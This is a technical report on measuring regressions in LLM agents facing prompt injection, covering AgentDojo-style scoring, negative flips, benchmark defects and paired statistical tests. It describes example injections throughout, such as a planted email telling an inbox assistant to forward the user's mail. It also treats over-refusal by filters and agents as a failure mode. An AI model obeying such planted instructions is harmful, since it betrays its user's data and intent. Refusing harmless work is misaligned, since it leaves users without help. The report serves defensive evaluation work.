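# Measuring and reducing regressions when LLM agents are updated or filtered on adversarial tasks

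## What counts as a regression on an adversarial task

In software engineering, a regression is the loss of something that worked before a change. AI agents can regress too. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as an email client or a web browser, and reading the results. Developers often switch an agent to a newer model, reword its instructions or put a security check in front of it, and any of these changes can break tasks the agent used to complete. Agents also read a lot of text by strangers, some of it written to make the agent fail or do something its user never asked for. A task is adversarial if its inputs include text written for this purpose. Regressions are harder to measure on adversarial tasks than on ordinary ones because an agent can get worse by obeying attackers more often or by refusing so much that its user gets nothing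 done.

A user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's inbox. The assistant calls a tool to list the messages, then opens each one. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in data the agent reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces agents' vulnerability to these attacks to the fact that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

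Two kinds of change can alter what happens next. One is an update, meaning any change to the agent's model, its weights or its harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the system that situates the model and mediates its interaction with the environment. For the inbox assistant, this includes the standing instructions, any notes saved from earlier sessions and the code that fetches the mail. The harness can affect how often attacks succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt the AgentDojo benchmark around its own agent code, and UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page reports that attackers reached their goal against GPT-4o in 31.4% of cases, while the original leaderboard lists 47.69% for the same release of the model. Some of that gap may come from differences in task versions.

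The other kind of change is a filter, a component that blocks, removes or rewrites text before the agent reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CV with a hidden line ordering the model to call the candidate the best fit. The paper's filter deletes that line and passes on the rest. A filter doesn't change the agent itself, but it can still cause a regression. In this case, the old version is the agent without the filter and the new version is the agent with it.

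### Three scores

Debenedetti and colleagues defined the scores that most later work uses. Their benchmark has 97 user tasks, which can each run without an attack, and 629 security cases, which each pair a user task with an attacker's goal. After a run, a program inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to see what changed. They avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

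*Benign utility* is the share of tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's instruction. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Security papers tend to lead with the attack success rate, which is close to useless on its own. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. *CapLite* (2026), a defence that checks an agent's actions against what the user's request allows, reports no successful attack in 13,935 episodes across 15 models. However, utility under attack averages 29.0% with the defence and 50.2% without it, a loss of about two fifths of the work the undefended agents got done. In tests described in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026),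 the detector DeBERTa and the filter PromptArmor both had an attack success rate of 7.5%, but utility was 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

A low attack success rate may not reflect caution. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, and suggested that weak models fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons they fail at the user's. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on part of AgentDojo and found that the planted text reached them in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs. In the rest, the agent never opened the poisoned message, so its good behaviour is not evidence of resistance.

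A drop in benign utility shows how much a filter hurts an agent's performance when nobody is attacking, which is most of the time for most users. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector in AgentDojo that wrongly flagged harmless text so often that GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 69.0% to 41.5%.

It isn't safe to drop utility under attack and keep only benign utility and attack success rate, because those two can miss an attack that stops the agent from doing its task. The inbox assistant would score well on both if it summarized clean mail well and never forwarded anything to strangers, even if it abandoned the summary whenever it encountered a planted note. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore treat utility under attack as a measure of robustness to denial of service. Most of the models they tested in 2024 lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility when attacks were present.

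Sources define this score differently. The AgentDojo paper counts a case as a success only if the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Many others, including *Kairos* (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Wang and colleagues, and the AISI page, count completion alone. Under that definition, an agent that summarises the inbox for the user and then forwards it to the attacker counts as a success for both. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the scores "are not mutually exclusive".

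Shahriyar and colleagues counted 186 attacked runs, about 7% of the total, in which the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's. Their agents had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the share will differ for stronger ones, but published totals put limits on it. AISI reports that GPT-4o completed 49.4% of tasks under attack, with an attack success rate of 31.4%. If every successful attack fell on a completed task, utility under attack in the strict sense would be 18.0%; if none did, it would be 49.4%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rates of 71.9% and 8.5%, the range is 63.4% to 71.9%. The loose definition can therefore overstate utility by as much as the attack success rate, so it does little harm when attacks rarely succeed.

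The strict definition is the right one for regressions because the loose one can miss them. Suppose the old assistant summarised the inbox and ignored the planted note, and the new one summarises the inbox but also obeys the note. The loose definition would not count this as a regression, because both assistants did the user's task. From here on, an agent *passes* an attacked task only if it does the user's task and does not do the attacker's.

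### The negative flip

All three scores are averages, so they can hold steady or rise even when the new version fails some tasks that the old version passed. Each such task is called a *negative flip*, the usual unit for counting regressions.

The idea comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an update to photo software that makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels old photos it used to get right. To the owner of the photos, every new mistake feels like a step backward. The paper measures how often this happens by comparing pairs of models on the same images. On about 3% of the images, AlexNet, an early image network, was right and the far more accurate ResNet-152 was wrong. The paper also proposes a way to train the new model to make fewer of these mistakes.

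*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to language with GLUE, a collection of text-classification tasks. One task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Moving from the smaller to the larger version of the language model BERT raised accuracy on this task by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the cases flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the gain. Chat models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which one Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor named the howler monkey.

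*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) counts an agent's flips from pass to fail after changes to its prompt, code or tool wrappers, with the language model unchanged. This report uses "regression" in the same sense, but on an adversarial task "pass" has the strict meaning given above.

Take a made-up comparison on 200 attacked tasks.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 130 | 20 |
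| Old version fails | 22 | 28 |

The old version passes 150 of 200 tasks (75%), and the new one passes 152 (76%). Utility under attack improves slightly on average, but the new version fails 20 tasks that the old one passed, while passing 22 that the old one failed. The change in the average is the gains minus the losses, (22 − 20) / 200, so neither number can be recovered from it. The same rise from 75% to 76% could occur with anywhere from no lost tasks (and two gained) to 48 lost tasks (and 50 gained).

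The literature has two ways of turning those 20 tasks into a rate, often under the same name. Yan and colleagues divide by all the tasks, as do Xie and colleagues:

20 / 200 = 10%

Sheng and Lu divide by the tasks the old version passed, and so does Zhang:

20 / (130 + 20) = 13.3%

Both denominators are valid. Dividing by all tasks gives the share of the whole workload that broke, which can be compared directly with the average. Dividing by the old passes gives the share of previously working tasks that broke, which a user of the old version is more likely to want to know. The two rates differ most when the old version was weak. If it had passed only 40 of the 200 tasks and the update broke 20 of those, the first rate would still be 10%, but the second would be 50%. This is often the case with attacked tasks, since many agents pass few of them. Readers cannot compare a "negative flip rate"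 with other results without knowing its denominator, so the safest practice is to publish the four counts in the table, from which they can calculate either rate.

Yan and colleagues also offer a *relative* rate for comparing results across test sets of different difficulty. It divides the first rate by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate, which is the share of tasks expected to flip if the two versions failed independently. In the example, that share is 0.75 × 0.24, or 18%, so the relative rate is 10 / 18, or about 56%. The new version therefore breaks a little over half as many tasks as an unrelated agent with the same accuracy would.

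### Why a task was lost

A negative flip shows that an agent now fails a task it used to pass, but not why. On adversarial tasks, this happens for three broad reasons, and each needs a different fix.

The agent may have regressed because the attacker deceived it. For example, the new version of the inbox assistant reads the planted note and forwards the mail, whereas the old one continued with the summary. The attack success rate measures this incompletely, because an agent can follow the injection but fail at the attacker's task. It can also leave the user's task unfinished; *Kairos* notes that undefended agents that follow an injection often abandon what the user asked for. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the injection had no effect.

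The agent may also have refused or stalled on harmless material. Filters are an obvious cause. Wang and colleagues point to an AgentDojo email titled "TODOs for the week", whose items are phrased as commands, as to-do items usually are. A filter that strips out every command would remove most of the email's content, and the assistant could no longer report what the user has to do. Updates also cause such losses, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that write themselves notes after each task, and finds that broad, vague notes harm performance on previously solved tasks much more than specific notes do. *SEAGym* (2026) records a harness update after which all 40 tasks in a batch ended in configuration errors, including 16 that had passed before. If those tasks had contained attacks, the broken version would have had an attack success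 rate of zero, because an agent that cannot start cannot obey an attacker.

The *SecOPD* study trained a model to resist injections, then manually reviewed 46 ordinary maths problems that the model had solved before this training but not after it. Only 4 were reasoning errors. In 20, the final answer addressed an unrelated problem, and in 10 the model never finished its answer. In the other 12, about a quarter of the apparent regression, the answer was correct but the scoring program failed to recognise it.

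Deception and over-refusal are hard to reduce together, and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that for some inputs it is impossible. For example, an agent may receive a message saying that a colleague has changed address and wants the report sent to the new one. The message could be true or an attacker could have written it, but the text is identical in both cases and the agent cannot check. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must forward the report with the same probability in both cases. Lowering that probability makes the agent less likely to be fooled by an attacker and more likely to let down an honest colleague, by the same amount. The argument covers only claims the agent cannot verify, so agents still have plenty of room to improve on the others. It also suggests why an update that fixes one kind of flip so often produces the other.

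The remaining cause is chance, which comes in two forms. The first is randomness in training. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore imply a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no change in overall accuracy. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT with new random seeds and found negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four language tasks. These losses are real for anyone who depends on the lost cases, and running the new model again will not recover them, but they are not evidence that the developers' intended change was a bad one.

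The other form arises when the agent runs. Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o's results vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go a different way. If an agent completes each of 200 tasks nine times out of ten and is run twice with no changes, on average 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 tasks will pass the first time and fail the second. The table above had 20 such tasks, so it would take repeated runs and a significance test to distinguish that update from no update.

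Some failures can be sorted by cause without statistics. If the attacker's goal was met in the new run but not in the old one, the agent probably failed because it was deceived. If the goal was not met in the new run, the next step is to rerun the task without the planted text. A version that still fails on the clean inbox has a problem that the attack did not cause. A task that passes on a second or third attempt with nothing changed may not have regressed, since a single earlier run may have made it look more reliable than it was.

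## Build the test set and decide how to score it

The best source of test tasks is the work users already give the agent, with private details removed. The test set should include three versions of each task: clean, attacked and hard benign. Developers need the clean version to rerun a failed task without the planted attack text. The hard benign version contains harmless text that looks like an attack, such as a manual full of commands.

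For the inbox assistant, all three versions ask for a summary of the same morning's mail. The clean inbox holds only ordinary messages. The attacked inbox adds a stranger's message telling the agent to forward the user's mail. The hard benign inbox instead adds a colleague's message that lists the user's jobs for the week, phrased as commands, which the agent should include in the summary. If the agent fails only with the stranger's message, the attack is the likely cause. If it fails only with the colleague's, the agent or its filter is probably reacting to anything that sounds like an order. The inboxes should otherwise be identical, and the two added messages should have about the same length and position, since those could also explain a failure.

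One part of the set should stay frozen, so that next year's agent faces the same tasks as this year's. Public benchmarks can change while keeping the same name. AgentDojo had 629 security cases in its 2024 paper, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports 949, so two AgentDojo scores may come from different tests. A developer who finds a mistake in the frozen part has to fix it, give the set a new version number and run the old agent again.

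Frozen attacks become less useful over time, though. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack without being robust, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding new attacks. The developer should therefore add new attacks to another part of the test set regularly. Scores on that part will change whenever the attacks get harder or easier, so the developer needs to run both the old and the new agent on each batch. Some tasks and attacks should also be held out, so that nobody uses them to build, choose or tune the agent.

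### How AgentDojo makes its cases

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated applications and wrote user tasks and attacker goals for each. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same application.

| Application | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
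| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

An application is a collection of data, such as an inbox and a calendar, that the agent reads and changes through its tools. Some of the text in this data has empty slots for injections. To run a case, the test program writes an injection for the attacker's goal, puts it in the slots and gives the agent the user's request. Each user task has a list of tool calls that would solve it, which helps attack designers place the injection in something the agent has to open.

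Two short functions score the run. The utility function checks the agent's answer and the data before and after the run, and returns whether the agent did the user's task. The security function returns whether the attacker reached their goal. A run passes in the strict sense if the agent did the task and the attacker failed. Logging whether the agent opened the planted text is also useful, because the small models that Shahriyar and colleagues tested often did not.

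Pairing requests with goals produces many cases with little work, but it makes holding some out harder. The 240 workspace cases contain only 40 requests and 6 goals, so a random split would put nearly every request and goal on both sides. Setting aside whole requests and whole goals is better. Holding out 10 requests and 2 goals leaves 30 × 4 = 120 cases for development and 10 × 2 = 20 in which both are new. The other 100 combine a familiar request with a new goal or the reverse, and can help show whether the new request or the new goal caused a loss. AgentDojo covers only clean and attacked versions, so a developer who builds on it still has to write the hard benign ones.

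### Defects in existing benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that in some AgentDojo cases the injection overwrites information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay. No agent can complete such a task, however well it resists the attack. These cases lower utility under attack and hide regressions, because a task that every version fails can't become a negative flip.

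Other AgentDojo checks are too rigid. One Slack task asks the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to a particular person. The utility function requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary plus a second message fails. With the paper's repaired checks and relocated injections, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

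Some of those 11 points may be too generous for measuring regressions, since the paper counts only whether the agent completed the user's task. The run should pass if the second Slack message is a harmless duplicate, but the security function should fail it if the message is what the attacker wanted. Checking task completion and security separately handles both cases correctly.

Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacked tasks, has worse problems. Its test program adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The benchmark's utility score depends only on which tools the agent calls, because the tools return canned replies whatever the agent sends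 them. Llama 70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step. An update that taught it to call only the tools it needed could not raise that score, and one wrong choice would look like a regression.

A third benchmark, InjecAgent, reports attack success but not utility. The paper recommends against using numbers from either InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future security evaluations and offers a revised AgentDojo instead.

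A few scripted dummy agents would catch most of these defects before a real agent runs. A script that makes the correct tool calls should pass the attacked version, which it can't do if the injection has overwritten the bill. It should still pass if it also sends a harmless duplicate message. Scripts that do nothing, or that call every tool, should fail the user's task. A script that carries out the attacker's instruction should trigger the security function.

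### Slices

A slice is a group of related cases that the developer scores separately. The clean, attacked and hard benign versions are natural slices, and the developer can also group cases by the attacker's goal or by where the planted text appears. The total score can stay the same when an agent gets better at ignoring planted text in web pages but worse at ignoring it in calendar invitations.

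One way to choose test slices is by risk. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a separate test objective for each of six risks, including privacy leaks and adversarial misuse. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried a version of this on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 coding prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Authentication and SQL code stayed stable across models, but output for tasks that required JSON drifted. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python.

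The study was small and manual, included no tasks under attack and gave no pass rates. One SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change by the provider, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, used a program to choose the slices. They took a coding agent's results on 500 software issues and calculated ten measures of how it had worked on each, such as the share of its steps spent on testing. An evolutionary algorithm then repeatedly divided the issues into slices at random and recombined the best divisions. It favoured slices in which the agent passed nearly everything or failed nearly everything, and in which it had worked in similar ways. The slices had between 5 and 19 issues. On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a slice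 had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. CASPER had an advantage in this comparison because only its search optimizes that measure directly.

These uniform slices are meant to save work after an update. The developer runs one to four issues from each slice on the new version, and CASPER ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. Its rankings beat random order by 7.7% to 49.5% on a score that rewards finding the regressed slices early.

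An agent's total score can rise while its scores on some slices of the test set fall. When Muse and colleagues replaced the model Devstral with Kimi K2, the share of issues solved rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but results got worse on 13 of the 52 slices. In another comparison, changing the prompt raised the total from 37.8% to 62.4%, but results got worse on 12 of 60 slices.

Some of those losses are probably noise. Muse and colleagues count any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, and half the slices in the Kimi comparison had six issues or fewer. The method also groups issues that the old version happened to pass, and a slice with a perfect score can only fall. Suppose an agent passes each of six issues 95% of the time and passed all six in the first run. Even without an update, the chance that it fails at least one in a second run is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Results on attacked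 tasks often vary between runs, so it is safer to define their slices by facts known in advance, such as the attacker's goal. CASPER has no results on attacked tasks, and its ten measures are specific to coding.

Slices can also correspond to the agent's components. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests for a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. Much of such an agent is ordinary code around the model, including the parts that recalculate prices and scan messages for attacks. The 238 test cases fall into 23 slices, and most test one component each without calling the model. The component tests take 2.4 seconds to run, whereas a single live conversation typically takes 73 seconds.

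To test whether this would locate a regression, they broke seven components one at a time. When they made the attack scanner allow everything through, the total score fell by 5 points, which a developer might dismiss as noise. The scanner's slice fell by 63 points, and no other slice moved. Across the six faults with local effects, the total fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the matching slice by 25 to 91. The seventh fault, in the component that recognizes menu items, which many others depend on, lowered the scores on nine slices.

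Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in the matching slice is close to automatic, because they wrote each slice to test a particular component. The more useful finding is that results on the other slices mostly stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that makes the agent and chose the faults themselves, so we still don't know how well the method locates unplanned faults. The method also can't detect whether a model has become easier to deceive, because it doesn't run a model.

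Two of their practices suit any test set. They report a slice with no cases as untested instead of scoring it 100%, which exposed four gaps in their own suite. They also rebuild the whole environment before each pass. When they reused it, orders left over from one pass caused failures in the next, and slices appeared to regress although nothing had changed.

### Runs that do not finish normally

Some runs end in a timeout, a refusal or an error, and the developer should decide how to score them before seeing any results.

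| How the run ended | User's task | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran out of time or steps | Check what it left behind | Check what it left behind |
| Agent refused | Failed | Check what it left behind |
| Filter stopped the run | Failed | Check what it left behind |
| Provider's service failed | No score; run again | No score; run again |

The scorer should check whether the attacker's goal was met even when a run was cut short, because the assistant may have forwarded the mail before it timed out. Both versions need the same limits on time and steps. A refusal fails the user's task even when the planted text was dangerous, because the user still has no summary. The exception is a task where stopping is the correct outcome, and its utility function should accept a refusal.

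A run that a filter stops counts the same way, even though the agent had no chance to finish the task. Suppose a filter stops 40 of 100 attacked runs and the agent passes 54 of the other 60. Utility under attack is 54%. Leaving out the stopped runs would raise it to 90% and hide the utility lost to the filter. If the filter only deletes some text and the agent continues, the normal checks apply. On clean and hard benign versions, every stop is also a false positive and belongs in a separate count.

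A provider outage is not evidence about the agent, so the developer should rerun the affected case up to a fixed number of times. If it still fails, the developer should drop it for both versions and report how many cases were dropped. An error that the agent caused, such as by sending a request too long for the model, counts as an agent failure. If the provider's safety system rejected the request, the case counts as a filter stop.

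*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) keeps a benchmark run if at least 80% of its questions have valid results, and calculates the pass rate from those. This is reasonable when errors are random. On attacked tasks, the missing results, up to a fifth of the total, could be the cases that triggered a safety system, so an update that caused more of these errors might appear to improve the agent.

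### State checks and model judges

AgentDojo's functions are state checks: code that inspects the data after a run. A model judge is a second language model that reads the results and classifies the run as a success or failure. Judges can assess things that are hard to check in code, such as whether a summary covers the important messages, but their errors can be hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues cite their own companion preprint, in which a model judge reported no failures in a batch of 100 rounds where human reviewers found 23 defects. For an attacked task, it makes sense to use state checks for the attacker's goal and every action that leaves a trace, and a judge only for the quality of the text.

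A judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate can still give a fair comparison of averages. The trouble starts when its error rate differs between versions, perhaps because the new agent writes longer answers or uses a different format. Take 200 tasks and two versions that both truly pass the same 140 of them, or 70%. With the old version, the judge wrongly fails 5% of good runs and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones:

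140 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.05 = 133 + 3 = 136 passes, or 68%

With the new version it wrongly fails 15% of good runs, and still wrongly passes 5% of bad ones:

140 × 0.85 + 60 × 0.05 = 119 + 3 = 122 passes, or 61%

The new version appears to score 7 points lower, even though it performs as well as the old one. The judge's errors distort the flip counts even more. If its errors on the two versions are independent, about 23 tasks will appear to go from pass to fail and about 9 from fail to pass. Even if the judge had a 5% error rate on both versions, about 9 or 10 tasks would wrongly appear to go from pass to fail, while the two averages would be identical.

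The remedy is to have people score a sample of runs from each version without knowing which version produced them. If *a* is the share of good runs the judge fails and *b* is the share of bad runs it passes, then

true pass rate = (measured rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the new version this gives (0.61 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 0.70, which is correct. The samples must be fairly large, because an estimate of *a* from 100 good runs has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points when the true value is 15%. The formula corrects the average but can't identify which flips are false, so someone should also read the flipped runs. Code can make the same kind of mistake, as the scoring program in the *SecOPD* study did.

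### Smaller test sets

With three versions of each task and several runs of each, the full set soon becomes expensive to run. A study by She and Lin examined how much of a benchmark a developer can skip. They studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users and a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours to run. Of 574 past runs, they used the earlier half to choose questions and the later half to test their choices.

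Running 200 questions, or 38.5% of the set, was enough to estimate the full score closely. The most accurate method, which picked each question based on the agent's earlier answers in the same run, missed the full score by 1.03 percentage points on average, compared with 1.40 for a fixed subset and 1.79 for a random sample. To build the fixed subset, She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from past results, sorted the questions into 200 groups from easiest to hardest and took the middle one from each. They chose the fixed subset for everyday use because it is simple and keeps the questions the same in every run. Using the same questions matters even more for finding negative flips, which can be detected only when both versions attempt the same task.

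They also tried reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed. This was less accurate for the same amount of work. It is also a poor fit for regression testing, because users probably rely on the tasks the agent has always passed, and skipping those tasks would hide any new failures on them.

She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure missed regressions, false alarms or whether a smaller set would lead to the same release decisions. Their benchmark also had no attacked tasks. A subset that estimates the average score closely is weak evidence on any of these points. If an update breaks three particular tasks out of 519, a random 200-question subset will miss all three about 23% of the time. The fixed subset's average error is also larger than one point, so it could hide a net loss of that size. A small set is therefore suitable for frequent checks during development,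 but the full set should be run before release. Both sets should include every task that covers the most harmful attacks.

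## Compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks

The developer can run the old and new versions of the agent on the test set and compare the results task by task. Suppose the inbox assistant gets a new model, and each version attempts the same 200 attacked tasks once.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 126 | 24 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 40 |

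The old version passes 150 of 200 tasks (75%) and the new one passes 136 (68%). This drop of 7 percentage points may mean the new version is worse, or it may be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two versions were equally good.

The test uses only the 34 discordant tasks, those on which the versions disagree. The 126 tasks that both pass and the 40 that both fail don't affect the difference between the two scores. If the versions were equally good, each discordant task would be equally likely to favor either one, like a fair coin toss. The chance that 34 tosses split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10, in either direction, is 2.4%. This gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.024, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance.

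The other 166 tasks still affect the estimated size of the loss, because they are part of the total. If *b* is the number of tasks lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the total, then

loss = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (24 − 10) / 200 = 7 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(34 − 0.98) / 200 = 2.87 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 7 points, from about 1.4 to 12.6. The new version is probably worse, but the loss could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very serious.

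McNemar's test checks for a net change, so it can miss many losses and gains that cancel out. The made-up comparison in the first section has more discordant tasks (20 lost and 22 gained), but its p-value is 0.88. The p-value therefore can't replace the four counts.

The exact test has several approximations, and the choice between them rarely matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated five paired tests and found that all had false alarm rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. The exact test detected real differences slightly less often, with a median rate of 76% against 79% for the standard approximation. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks and an approximation otherwise. For the example, its approximation gives a p-value of 0.026 instead of 0.024.

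### What pairing saves

If the developer had run the two versions on different sets of 200 tasks and got the same scores, the p-value would be about 0.12 and the interval would run from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 15.8. Some tasks are harder than others for both versions, so with separate sets, one version may get easier tasks by chance. The test has to allow for that possibility, which pairing removes by giving both versions the same tasks.

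The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the two versions' results. When the versions have similar scores, an unpaired test needs about 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many tasks for each version. In the example ρ is 0.59, so an unpaired test would need about 2.5 times as many. Kotawala measured the same ratio on 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The median was 2.15, and the middle half fell between 1.60 and 2.75. The comparisons used question-answering, commonsense and maths benchmarks, so the ratio could be different for agents. Two versions of one agent should resemble each other more than two unrelated models, which raises the correlation, but randomness over many steps lowers it.

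Kotawala also gives the number of tasks a paired test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the task-by-task difference, which is 0.165 in the example. The developer would need about 265 tasks to detect a loss of 7 points. With 200 tasks, the test would detect a true loss of that size only about 68% of the time. A significant result from 200 tasks is therefore partly luck, and a repeat of the test could easily give a non-significant one.

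The formula is worth using directly, because a common shortcut can give only half the number of tasks needed. Most sample-size calculators assume unpaired data, so users may multiply the calculator's answer by (1 − ρ) to adjust for pairing. Kotawala tried this with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The correct number was 1,028 tasks, but three of the five tools and formulas led to 515. Those three base the number per version on the variance of one version's results, but the variance of a paired difference depends on both versions.

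Small differences are hard to detect even with pairing. All seven of Kotawala's comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less had too few questions to meet the 80% standard, while all 23 with gaps above 5 points had enough.

### When to add runs and when to add tasks

A test result can vary because the developer happened to choose these tasks, or because the agent happened to act this way on each of them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity:

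total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task

For a paired comparison, the variance between tasks concerns the difference between the versions. It is large if the new version is much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Running each task more often averages out the run noise but leaves the task noise unchanged. If the developer uses *n* tasks and runs each version *k* times on each one, then

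standard error = √((task variance + run variance / *k*) / *n*)

To estimate the run variance, the developer can run each version twice on each task and count how often the two results differ. If a version passes a given task with probability *p*, its two results differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single run. Suppose the results differ on 12% of tasks for each version of the inbox assistant. Each version then has a run variance of 0.06, and the run variance of the difference between versions is 0.12. The total variance in the example is 0.165, so the remaining 0.045 is variation between tasks.

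By the same figures, if the developer had run the old version twice, about 24 tasks would have come out differently, 12 in each direction. Many of the 24 losses among the 34 discordant tasks may therefore not be lasting regressions, even though the overall loss is significant.

The next table shows what more testing would achieve.

| Test | Runs of each version | Standard error | Margin either side at 95% |
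|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 2.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

With a fixed number of runs, new tasks are always better than repeats if they take no work to create, because they reduce both kinds of noise. But someone has to write and check each attacked task. If adding a task uses as much of the budget as *c* extra runs of both versions, it is most efficient to run each task about √(*c* × run variance / task variance) times. With the figures above and *c* = 10, that is about five runs per task.

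Wang's measurements suggest that repeats are often worth the money, because run noise was usually larger than task noise in comparisons between language models. With one unpaired run, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can typically detect only differences of 11 points or more. Pairing alone or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to 8 points. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because each method removes a different part of the noise.

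Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The standard error from run noise was about six times that from task noise. A paired test of single results gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. These tasks contained no attacks, but with attacks too, two closely related versions probably vary more between runs than they differ in which tasks they can do.

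Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It can change the average score as well as the noise, so the developer may be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one users have.

Repeated runs are also the right choice when the developer cares about particular tasks. If the test set includes every known attack that could empty a user's bank account, the developer needs to know whether the agent resists those attacks, and can't learn that by adding other kinds of tasks.

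McNemar's test needs a pass or fail for each task, so it doesn't fit repeated runs, where a task can score 0.6. The developer can instead average the runs for each task, take the difference between the versions and use a paired bootstrap. Each bootstrap draw picks 200 tasks at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and calculates their average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Treating 200 tasks with five runs each as 1,000 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow.

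### Attacks that share a user task

Different attacks on the same user request cause a similar problem. Suppose the 200 attacked tasks combine 40 user requests with five attacks each. If the new model is bad at summarizing long email threads, it will probably fail all five versions of any request that involves one. McNemar's test will count that single weakness as five pieces of evidence.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect:

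design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster and *r* is the within-cluster correlation of the difference between the two versions. If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 200 tasks carry as much information as about 111 independent ones. For the same results, the standard error rises from 2.87 to 3.86 points and the interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 14.6, so the loss is no longer significant.

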